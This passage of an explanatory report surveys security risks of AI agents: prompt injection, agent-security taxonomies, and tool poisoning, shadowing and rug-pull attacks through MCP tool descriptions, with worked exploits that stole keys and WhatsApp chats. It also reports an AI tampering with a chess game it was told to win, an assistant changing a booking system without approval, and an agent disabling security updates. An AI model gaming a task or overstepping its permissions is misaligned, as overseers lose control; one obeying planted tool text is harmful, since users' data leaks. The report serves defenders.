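# Security Risks of AI Agents: Attacks on Tool Use and Multi-Agent Orchestration

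## How AI agents use tools and take instructions from text

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software and reads the result. Coding agents edit files and run tests. Browsing agents fill in forms on websites, and some companies now let agents sort security alerts or change settings on live machines. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats the definition of an agent as unsettled. Its working definition is a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user.

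An agent receives its instructions as text. Web pages, emails, log files and messages from other agents also reach it as text, and strangers write some of them. An agent that mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction may forward someone's mail or open a firewall, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Attackers can therefore manipulate an agent without breaking into any program, by working through its symbolic substrate, the text and other symbols in which it receives instructions, stores state and communicates.

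### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a request. Four steps repeat:

1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. In Codex this starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the developer's instructions. Notes on permissions and the working directory follow, and then the user's request.
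2. The model continues that text. Its output is either an answer to the user or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. A typical early call asks for the shell command that prints a project's README file.
3. Software outside the model executes the call.
4. The software appends the call and its output to the context and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user and no further tool call. One request can take hundreds of calls.

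The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the command or sends the email, so ordinary program code can refuse a call before it is carried out. The context grows with each call. Codex adds new text to the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. The model therefore still reads a file from the second call when it reaches the fortieth, and reads it again when the user sends a new request. Once the context gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which may omit a given sentence.

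### What a tool looks like to the model

A model normally chooses a tool without seeing the program behind it. It gets a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts. The definition of a tool for searching a company's logs could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_logs",
  "description": "Return log lines from one machine. Use this before drawing conclusions about an alert.",
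  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "machine": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the machine" },
      "hours": { "type": "integer", "description": "How far back to search" }
    },
    "required": ["machine"]
  }
}
```

The second sentence of the description specifies when the model should use the tool. A model needs such guidance to pick the right tool, so a tool description is partly an instruction by design.

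An agent's developer supplies some tools, and users add others, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard that tool servers use to describe their tools to agents and receive calls. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, the AI application, from servers, programs that offer tools and may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The host connects to each server through a separate client. Each client sends a `tools/list` request to get its server's tool definitions, and the host merges the definitions from all servers into one registry for the model. When the model outputs a call to one of these tools, the host sends a `tools/call` request with the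 tool's name and arguments to the server that offers it, then adds the reply to the conversation.

Whoever runs a server therefore writes text that enters the context both as a description before any call and as a result after one. The operator can also change the definitions later, and a host that subscribes to such changes will fetch the new ones mid-conversation. A program's working state may also pass through the model's text. Since the July 2026 version, MCP has kept no session between calls, so a server that tracks a shopping basket, for example, issues an identifier that the model copies into the next call.

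Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but a product can conform to the standard without this safeguard. The specification does require clients to distrust a tool's annotations, optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. The agent's own protection may not cover added tools. Bolin writes that Codex confines its shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

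### Handing work to other agents

Developers often split a large task among several agents. Orchestration means dividing the task and routing messages, results and permissions between the agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout in which a coordinator assigns subtasks to specialised agents, which share a short-term memory and a set of tools.

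Products differ in how much context they pass between agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent normally starts with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file, its tool definitions and a task description that the coordinator has written, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. It does not receive the coordinator's conversation or earlier tool results. The coordinator receives only the sub-agent's final message, however many files the sub-agent has read.

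In Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits all but a few of the main agent's tools unless the developer lists fewer. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* adds that if the user has turned off permission prompts for the main conversation, the sub-agent also runs without them, even if its own definition has a stricter setting.

OpenAI's kit for building agents also offers a different arrangement called a handoff, which appears to the model as a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that after the call, the new agent takes over and receives the whole previous conversation unless the developer filters it. Developers who want the first agent to remain responsible for the answer can instead let it call the specialist agent as a tool. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this option for manager-style work.

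Each arrangement creates a security risk. A full history carries third-party text word for word to the next agent. A summary drops most of that text, but whatever remains looks like another agent's finding, and the coordinator never saw where it came from. Claude Code scans a sub-agent's final message for imitations of its own control markers and neutralizes them. It does not remove or reword anything, so an ordinary English sentence passes through unchanged.

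A company's security team can serve as an example. The team is invented, but its agents do ordinary work. It runs four of them:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Requests from staff, reports from the other agents | Assign subtasks |
| Log reader | Log lines from the company's machines | Search logs and report |
| Ticket writer | Findings that the coordinator passes on | Create and edit tickets |
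| Repair agent | Tasks from the coordinator, tickets | Change firewall rules and user accounts |

Outsiders cannot talk to any of these agents, but they can write text that ends up in the logs, because servers record what visitors send them, including the username entered in a failed login. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, an article on a survey of agents in IT operations, says that attackers can also influence tickets, runbooks and chat transcripts, which shape the agent's decisions.

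### Why models confuse instructions with data

Computer security has a long history of machines treating data as commands. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay by the Austrian computer emergency team CERT.at, cites the American telephone network, which used a 2600-hertz tone as a control signal and responded to it even when a customer produced it with a whistle.

SQL injection is the best-known modern case. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website asks for a restaurant's name and pastes the answer between quotation marks in a query. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL ends the name early, and the database executes the rest as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, also known as prepared statements. The program fixes the command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately, so the database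 never interprets the name as a command.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it cannot be repaired in the same way. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database engine distinguishes commands from values, while a language model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. On this view, a developer cannot put a log line into a prompt and be certain that the model will treat it only as a value. Filters are also weaker against prompt injection. SQL has a strict grammar that a filter can look for, but almost any English sentence can be an instruction to a model, and an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. David C expects that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to limit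 the damage it can do.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the context in tags that give it a role, such as system, user or tool output, and by training models to rank the roles. The provider controls these tags, so Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan go too far, taken literally, when they write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of a token. Whether models follow the tags has to be tested by experiment.

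Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then applied them to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role under the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

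That evidence comes from one conversation in one small model. A second experiment is stronger evidence because it tested cause and effect. The researchers attacked several models with text that imitated the models' reasoning, then had another model reword the text to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The share of successful attacks fell from 61% to 10%, with the same pattern in every model. This suggests that a convincing imitation of a trusted source can outweigh the tags, even when they are present.

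### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is an attack in which a model follows untrusted text as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that an agent reads while working. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system.

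An attacker's gain depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. People can be confused deputies too. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The secretary followed the email's instructions instead of checking it, as the executive had intended. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls every tool the agent can call.

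In the security team's system, an attack can begin with a failed login. An outsider types a sentence into the username field, asking whoever reviews the log to report that someone locked a certain account by mistake. The server refuses the login and records the sentence, as it should. Later, the coordinator asks the log reader for a summary of the night's failed logins. The log reader calls its search tool, and the software adds several hundred log lines to its context, including the outsider's sentence, which reads like a request from a colleague. The model follows it and reports in the summary that the account was locked by mistake. The log reader can't change accounts, so at this stage the attacker has changed only the report.

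### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends on the whole test, including the wording of the attack, so it is a poor measure of a model on its own.

Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the file away. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Attacks that used a conventional fake command from the user succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the rate to 56–70%. The researchers also cite earlier tests in which human attackers who could adapt their wording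 succeeded almost 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks.

More attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker loses almost nothing from a failed login and can vary the wording each time.

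Success rates from different tests therefore cannot be ranked against each other, even when they share a name. In the security team's case, one tester might count a success as soon as the log reader repeats the planted claim, while another might count one only when the repair agent unlocks the account. The first tester could report a far higher rate for the same attack on the same four agents.

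## How surveys classify the risks

Researchers have not agreed on a list of the risks of AI agents. At least five surveys published since 2025 and two lists for organisations that run agents classify these risks differently. The same attack can appear under several names, and counts from different surveys rarely match.

### With an attacker and without one

Much of the disagreement is about scope. In an attack on an agent, an outsider manipulates an agent that works for somebody else, as with the sentence in the failed login. In an attack carried out with an agent, the attacker is the agent's user and directs it to do something harmful, such as searching another company's network for weaknesses.

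Agents also cause harm when nobody has attacked them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A filter for hostile text would not have prevented this, because there was none to detect.

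Surveys of agent security often cover more than one of these subjects. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separate the first two in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They judged that 60 of 113 systems built for security work had abilities an attacker could use, and discuss these separately from 86 papers on threats to agents. Yet those 86 papers include a chess experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, told to beat a strong chess program, tampered with the game in 88% of runs, although no outsider had interfered.

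Other surveys set different scopes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) excludes people's misuse of AI but includes agents that find and exploit software flaws on their own, because designers need to know what an agent could do before they decide what to allow. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) has the narrowest scope. It excludes ordinary model errors and includes only attacks with a concrete path to a security effect beyond a bad answer.

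### Sorting by task, entry point, layer and boundary

In their January 2026 survey, Lazer and colleagues start from the work of a security team and group the uses of agents into four areas: defence and daily operations, threat intelligence, enterprise automation and governance, and training and simulation. They also discuss system-wide risks, such as collusion between agents and failures that spread from one component to the next.

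A security manager can use this scheme to look up the risks of a task. The scheme is less useful for tracing an attack, since one planted log line could mislead agents in all four areas. The survey also rates risk by autonomy, using judgement rather than measurement, from minimal for a model that gives a single answer to very high for an agent that plans and learns continuously.

#### Where the attack enters

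Shahriar and colleagues ask which channel carries the attack to the agent. Of their 86 threat papers, 74 describe a specific channel, and some describe several:

| Entry point | Papers out of 74 |
|---|---|
| The user's request or the system prompt | 56.8% of papers |
| Tool responses | 24 |
| Observations of the environment, such as web pages and screenshots | 20 |
| Retrieved documents | 17 |
| Messages between agents | 5 |
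| The agent's own review of its work | 0 |

The channel in the top row is the only one that ordinary chatbots also have. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that researchers favour it because they can test it without setting up tools, memory or a second agent. The same reasoning applies to messages between agents, which only five papers cover. These messages may be just as dangerous as tool responses, but they are harder to study. Researchers also lack ready-made tests for them. Of the 25 threat papers that measure known weaknesses, 14 cover tool responses and none covers messages between agents.

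The survey then sorts the threats by whether they are new to agents. About half (50.5%) exist only because of the software around the model. Another 41.4% already exist in the model and either carry over to the agent unchanged or get worse. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, fall mostly in this second group. In one experiment the survey cites, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 12% in a chat window to 74% when it controlled a browser. The split matters to a company that hopes a better-trained model will solve its problems, because many of the attacks come in through parts the company added itself.

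Most of these attackers need little access. Among the 77 papers that state what access the attacker has, 51.9% assume the attacker can only send queries to the system, and 27.3% assume no access to the model.

#### Layers and timescales

Chu divides an agent system into seven layers according to what each part takes on trust.

| Layer | What the system trusts | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
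| 1. Foundation | The trained model | Hidden behaviour in the model's weights |
| 2. Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | A hijacked plan |
| 3. Memory | Whatever the agent retrieves | Poisoned memory |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool outputs | Indirect prompt injection |
| 5. Coordination | Messages from other agents | An agent that deceives its peers |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | Poisoned MCP tools |
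| 7. Governance | Logs of what the agent did | Harm that nobody can trace |

Chu combines these layers with four timescales, defined by the time between planting an attack and its harmful effect. The effect may be immediate, come later in the same session, or come in a later session through stored memory. The fourth timescale is not bounded by sessions. For example, a model may carry a hidden trigger from its training, or an agent's behaviour may drift over hundreds of sessions without any single cause. Timing affects who can notice an attack. If an agent stores a false fact in March and acts on it in May, neither session's log contains the whole event.

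Chu sorted 116 papers into the resulting 28-cell grid, placing some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Only nine placements (6.3%) are in the cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest timescales. Chu argues that these cells contain the most severe threats, but a count of papers cannot show how severe a threat is.

The coding rules probably make the corner look emptier than it is. Chu coded every paper alone and assigned ambiguous ones to the lower layer and the faster timescale, which moved them away from the corner. When Chu changed some of the assignments in a sensitivity analysis, the corner's share stayed below 9%, so the gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

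Chu also offers a proof that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the two layers share no data, from which the conclusion follows almost immediately. In a working agent, however, text from several layers ends up in the same context, where a single filter could check all of it. The result is better taken as a warning against relying on a narrow filter, such as one that inspects only tool outputs.

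#### Trust boundaries

A taxonomy from September 2026 gives more weight to the places where information passes between parties that should not fully trust each other. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and described 32 families of threats. Each family has a label of the form ⟨S, B, P, A⟩:

- S is the part of the system affected, such as memory or planning.
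- B is the boundary that the attack crosses: between agent and human, agent and agent, agent and tool, or agent and environment, with further boundaries for infrastructure, suppliers and governance.
- P is the security property that fails, such as confidentiality.
- A is the kind of system in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a chain of agents.

The labels can distinguish attacks that look alike. Two experiments may both send hostile messages across the boundary between agents, one to change an agent's answer and the other to extract private data. They have the same B but a different P, and a defence against one may give little protection against the other.

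The label A records past experiments and does not limit where a threat can occur. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials, and 16 of these tested single agents. The label does not record the order of events, so it cannot show how an attack moved from one part of a system to another.

### Truong-Le and colleagues' 284 attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues' November 2026 survey has the largest count of individual attacks, at 284. They screened 186 sources, including papers, security advisories and incident reports, and kept 98, from which they extracted the attacks and a catalogue of safeguards. Their search covered sources up to July 2026.

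They count attacks rather than papers. Two attacks count separately if they have different causes, target different parts of the system, require different access, or are planted or triggered differently enough to change the process. New wording or a different victim model is not enough.

Each attack then goes into exactly one of eight classes, according to its decisive cause. Two coders disagreed about an attack on a model with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The trigger took effect while the agent was using a tool, and one coder filed the attack under tools and the other under backdoors. It was finally classed under backdoors because the planted trigger, not the tool, caused the harm.

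| Class | Attacks | Share of attacks | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 | 24.65% | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 20.07% | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17.96% | 17 |
| Poisoning of memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 11.97% | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.45% | 10 |
| Backdoors and triggers | 19 | 6.69% | 14 |
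| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 6.34% | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 3.87% | 4 |

A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, that prepares an agent for a certain kind of task. The supply chain is everything a developer takes from others, including skills, software packages and models.

Truong-Le and colleagues also recorded where the attacker inserts each attack and what later activates it. These are selected pairs, so the numbers do not add up to 284:

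| Where the attacker inserts it | What activates it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description or schema | The agent selects or calls a tool | 33 |
| External content | The agent processes it, with immediate effect | 28 |
| Skill package or file | Code runs, or software builds it | 22 |
| Tool output or resource | The agent processes it, with immediate effect | 18 |
| Message between agents | The message spreads from agent to agent | 16 |
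| Prompt or context | The agent processes it, with immediate effect | 14 |
| Model weights, adapter or template | A trigger appears | 13 |
| Skill package or file | Someone installs, loads or updates the skill | 11 |
| Path by which the agent writes to memory | The agent recalls the memory | 10 |

Only three of the nine rows describe attacks that work as soon as the agent reads them. The other six depend on a later event, which may happen in a different component. A tester who gives an agent one hostile document and checks the next answer covers those three rows and little else. This test would miss a poisoned memory if the agent had no reason to recall it, and a backdoor if the tester did not happen to use the trigger.

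### What the counts can support

The 284 attacks are a sample of those that researchers and incident reporters have written about. As Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge, the sample does not measure how often criminals use each method or how much damage it does. Attacks that occurred in the wild, attacks carried out only in a laboratory, and theoretical attacks all count equally toward the total.

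Even the ranking within the literature depends on whether one counts attacks or papers. Tool attacks rank first by number of attacks, 70 to 57, but prompt injection ranks first by number of papers, 38 to 21. Papers on tools contribute an average of 3.3 attacks each, compared with 1.5 for papers on prompt injection. The counting rules may explain part of this difference. Hostile instructions in a web page, an email and a document can count as one attack because they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data, whereas variants of tool attacks may target different parts of the interface and so count separately.

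The search for sources also affected the number of attacks in each category. Of the 186 candidate sources, the researchers assigned 50 mainly to skills and supply chains and 8 mainly to multi-agent attacks. With so few sources focused on multi-agent attacks, the count of 18 is weak evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult.

Two people coded the sources independently before settling their differences. They agreed on the class of an attack 78.62% of the time, with a κ of 0.75. The statistic κ corrects for agreement by luck:

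κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.75 is a good result. However, it covers only the 159 attacks that both coders recorded and assigned to a class. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, making 367 different records, of which only 164 appeared on both lists.

The two coders therefore recorded the same attack and gave it the same class in about 125 of 367 cases, roughly a third. Some of the mismatches must come from one coder listing a single attack where the other listed two. The classes look fairly reliable, but the total of 284 is much less so, and another pair of coders could easily get a different number from the same 98 sources.

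Truong-Le and colleagues note that their definitions partly explain why all 19 backdoor attacks activate when a trigger appears and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread between agents. Their definition of memory attacks may also partly explain why 31 of 34 activate when the agent retrieves or recalls something, since an attack enters that class only if poisoned memory or retrieved material is essential to it. The figure for tool attacks is more informative. Of the 70 tool attacks, 53 activate when the agent selects or calls a tool, so a check at that moment could miss the other 17.

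Despite their different methods, the surveys show little published evidence on attacks between agents. These attacks make up 5 of 74 papers in one count and 18 of 284 attacks in another. The surveys draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Lists for organisations that run agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common web security flaws, published a list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The list's reviewers included representatives of the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, according to OWASP (2025). When the list launched, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), gave an example for most of the ten entries. The descriptions of the first four entries below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI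 Agent Risk List*.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective or decisions | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited | – |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker has compromised a tool, prompt or other component | GitHub MCP exploit |
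| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | – |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal passes through automated steps and does more damage at each | – |
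| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | – |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own initiative | Replit |

The entries can overlap. ASI04 covers where an attack comes from, ASI05 what the agent does, and ASI08 how the damage spreads, so a single incident could fall under all three. ASI10 does not require an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the risks are not theoretical, but they name no case for four of the ten, including both entries on failures that spread between agents or automated steps. A company can use the list to check for risks it has overlooked, but the numbering is not a measured order of danger.

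Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom followed with joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) divides the risks into five categories and illustrates them with invented scenarios.

**Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In one scenario, a purchasing agent can reach a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

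**Design and configuration risks** come from how the system was set up. In one example, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

**Behaviour risks** include both manipulated agents and agents that pursue a goal badly. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. In another, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

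**Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. For example, several agents can keep passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some invent results, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to another agent.

**Accountability risks** arise when it is difficult to establish afterwards what an agent did and who is responsible. The purchasing agent's normal-looking logs would also make this harder.

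The categories overlap, as the agencies expect. ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance* quotes their conclusion that such risks can "interact in unpredictable ways". For example, the agencies use the insider's request to illustrate behaviour risks, but the agent had permission to delete the logs and obeyed someone outside the privileged IT group, so tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion. The behaviour category also includes both prompt injection and misunderstood goals. An organisation that used the five categories to assign responsibilities would have to separate these two, because only prompt injection involves an adversary.

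### One poisoned tool description in seven schemes

Suppose the security team gives its log reader one more tool, which looks up the country an internet address belongs to. An outside firm runs the tool. Someone at the firm changes its description so that it asks agents to include the surrounding log lines with every address. The log reader complies, and the firm receives parts of the company's logs. Each scheme has a place for this attack:

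| Scheme | Where the attack belongs |
|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues | Defence and daily operations |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Tool responses; a threat specific to agents |
| Chu | Layer 6, the ecosystem |
| Baek and colleagues | Tool poisoning, and also manipulation of metadata and responses, both at the boundary between agent and tool |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Tools, MCP and the action layer; inserted in the description, activated when the agent selects or calls a tool |
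| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (OWASP) | ASI04, with a case for ASI01 |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Structural risks |

Lazer and colleagues' scheme shows the team that its log monitoring is in danger. The heading would be the same if the hostile sentence had come from a log line, so it doesn't show where to look for the cause.

Shahriar and colleagues correctly direct the team to its tools, but they group poisoned tool descriptions with tool responses, even though the model reads a description before it calls any tool. If the team took the heading literally and scanned only responses, it would miss the sentence in the description that caused the leak.

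Chu's layers separate hostile text in a tool's description (layer 6) from hostile text in its output (layer 4). This separation directs attention to whoever decides which outside tools the agents may use. Its drawback is that it splits one dishonest firm into two problems, even though the same person could write the same hostile sentence in both places.

Under Baek and colleagues' classification, the description falls into at least two families, and the loss of the log lines fits a third, contextual data leakage. This overlap makes the attack harder to count but easier to understand, because the team sees both how the hostile text got in and what damage it did. For the two families that cover the description, Baek and colleagues list only tests on single agents. The team runs four agents, so it would have to test for itself whether the coordinator and the repair agent are also at risk.

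Truong-Le and colleagues' classification is the most practical for an investigator because it identifies both where and when to look. Their worked example, a poisoned MCP description, is classed under tools because manipulation of the tool's interface is the decisive cause. Since the attack is counted in only one class, the totals don't show its similarity to prompt injection. The log reader leaked the lines because it followed text from someone with no right to instruct it, and the failed login worked the same way.

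A team that classifies an incident under OWASP's ASI04 should examine its suppliers, while a team that classifies it under ASI01 should examine how the agent came to change its behaviour. Both classifications are reasonable, so two companies could report the same incident under different numbers.

In the joint guidance, the attack falls under structural risks, where the agencies discuss tool use and third-party components. The agencies warn that misleading descriptions can make agents choose tools unreliably, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. That warning is about choosing the wrong tool, whereas the log reader gave away the logs even though it chose the right one.

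## Attacks through tool descriptions and add-on packages

The firm behind the security team's country look-up tool obtained the company's logs by changing the tool's description. This is tool poisoning, which means manipulating a tool's name, description or schema to steer the agents that read it. It can work even if an agent never calls the poisoned tool.

### From discovery to selection

People usually give an agent a new tool by installing a package, adding an entry from a public registry or copying a colleague's configuration file. The agent framework, the library used to build the agent, then puts the server's tool definitions into the context before the agent calls any tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined this step in the source code of eleven frameworks. All eleven passed tool descriptions on unchecked. None checked for embedded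 web addresses or text phrased as an order, or compared a description with its earlier version.

With a handful of tools, the model reads every definition and picks one. A large library needs an earlier step, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, call retrieval. A program called a retriever converts the user's request q and each description d into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keeps the k descriptions closest to the request:

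D<sub>k</sub> = the k descriptions in the library with the highest Sim(f(q), f(d))

Here f is the conversion and Sim measures similarity. The model receives only the tools in D<sub>k</sub>, so in a large library a tool's description affects both whether the model receives the tool and whether the model chooses it.

### Hidden instructions in a description

The simplest attack adds a malicious instruction to a tool's description. *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), from the agent security company Invariant Labs, named this attack "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on the coding agent Cursor. The malicious tool added two numbers and also accepted a free-text argument. Its description told the model to copy two credential files into that argument and explain the arithmetic to the user. Cursor's agent did so, and the tool's server received a private key for logging in to other machines.

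The attacker needed to control one server that the victim had connected. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a short summary, and even its expanded view hid the stolen key.

A tool description can also contain an instruction that takes effect later. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". Until then the user sees an ordinary chat, and a short test of the tool would probably find nothing wrong.

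### Shadowing

In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. This works because the host puts the definitions from all servers in front of the same model. In a second Cursor experiment, Invariant Labs connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious adding tool. The adding tool's description now included the claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to write to someone else, the agent sent the message to the attacker.

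The attacker had no control over the email server, and the agent never had to call the adding tool for the attack to work. The user saw a call to a trusted tool, and the only sign of the attack was the recipient's address in the arguments.

The same could happen to the security team. The country look-up tool's description might include an instruction for agents to leave one machine out of their log searches. The log reader would then call the genuine `search_logs` tool, get accurate results for the other machines, and report that nothing suspicious happened overnight.

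Many real tools are open to this kind of interference. *Les Dissonances* (2025) examined 66 tools from the repositories of two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and found 75% vulnerable to attacks in which one tool hijacks the agent's work to collect or corrupt another tool's data. This does not mean that anyone had attacked those tools.

### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, an attacker makes a harmful change to a tool the user has already approved. The attacker must still control the server or the channel that delivers updates. Some clients in 2025 displayed a tool's description at installation but did not notify users when it changed.

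Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, combined a rug pull with shadowing. The victim's agent had two servers, a trusted one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and one that the attacker ran. The attack went as follows:

1. On its first launch, the attacker's server offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact of the day, and the user approved it.
2. From the second launch, the server supplied a different description. It contained instructions to replace the recipient of any WhatsApp message with the attacker's number and to include earlier chats in the text.
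3. The user asked the agent to send a message. The agent sent it to the attacker, along with the chat history in its context.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have prevented the theft, because the agent sent the chat history through WhatsApp's own sending tool. Cursor's confirmation dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that looked like just a greeting. The chat history was on the same line, off the right side of the screen, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

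In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server and instead sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent leaked the victim's contacts, but the researchers found this attack somewhat harder and had to rework the message's text. They suspected that models treat tool descriptions as more authoritative than tool outputs.

A rug pull can also change a tool's code without changing its description. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared malicious code updates with malicious description updates in seven agent products, including Codex CLI and Claude Code. They installed a harmless tool for tidying text and then replaced it with a malicious update. The new version could keep permissions the user had granted to the old one. Malicious code achieved the attacker's goal in 100% of runs, and malicious descriptions did so in 20.2%.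 The code runs whenever the agent calls the tool, whereas the description works only if the model decides to make a further call.

The 20.2% figure covers widely different results. When every product used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent in Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and the agent in OpenCode made it in none. The scoring was also strict. In the test where the attacker wanted to replace a research note with a particular text, malicious descriptions led agents to overwrite the note in 42.4% of runs. The owner would have lost the note in all of those runs, but only those where the agent wrote the exact text, 14.4% of all runs, counted as successes.

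### Wording that wins the selection

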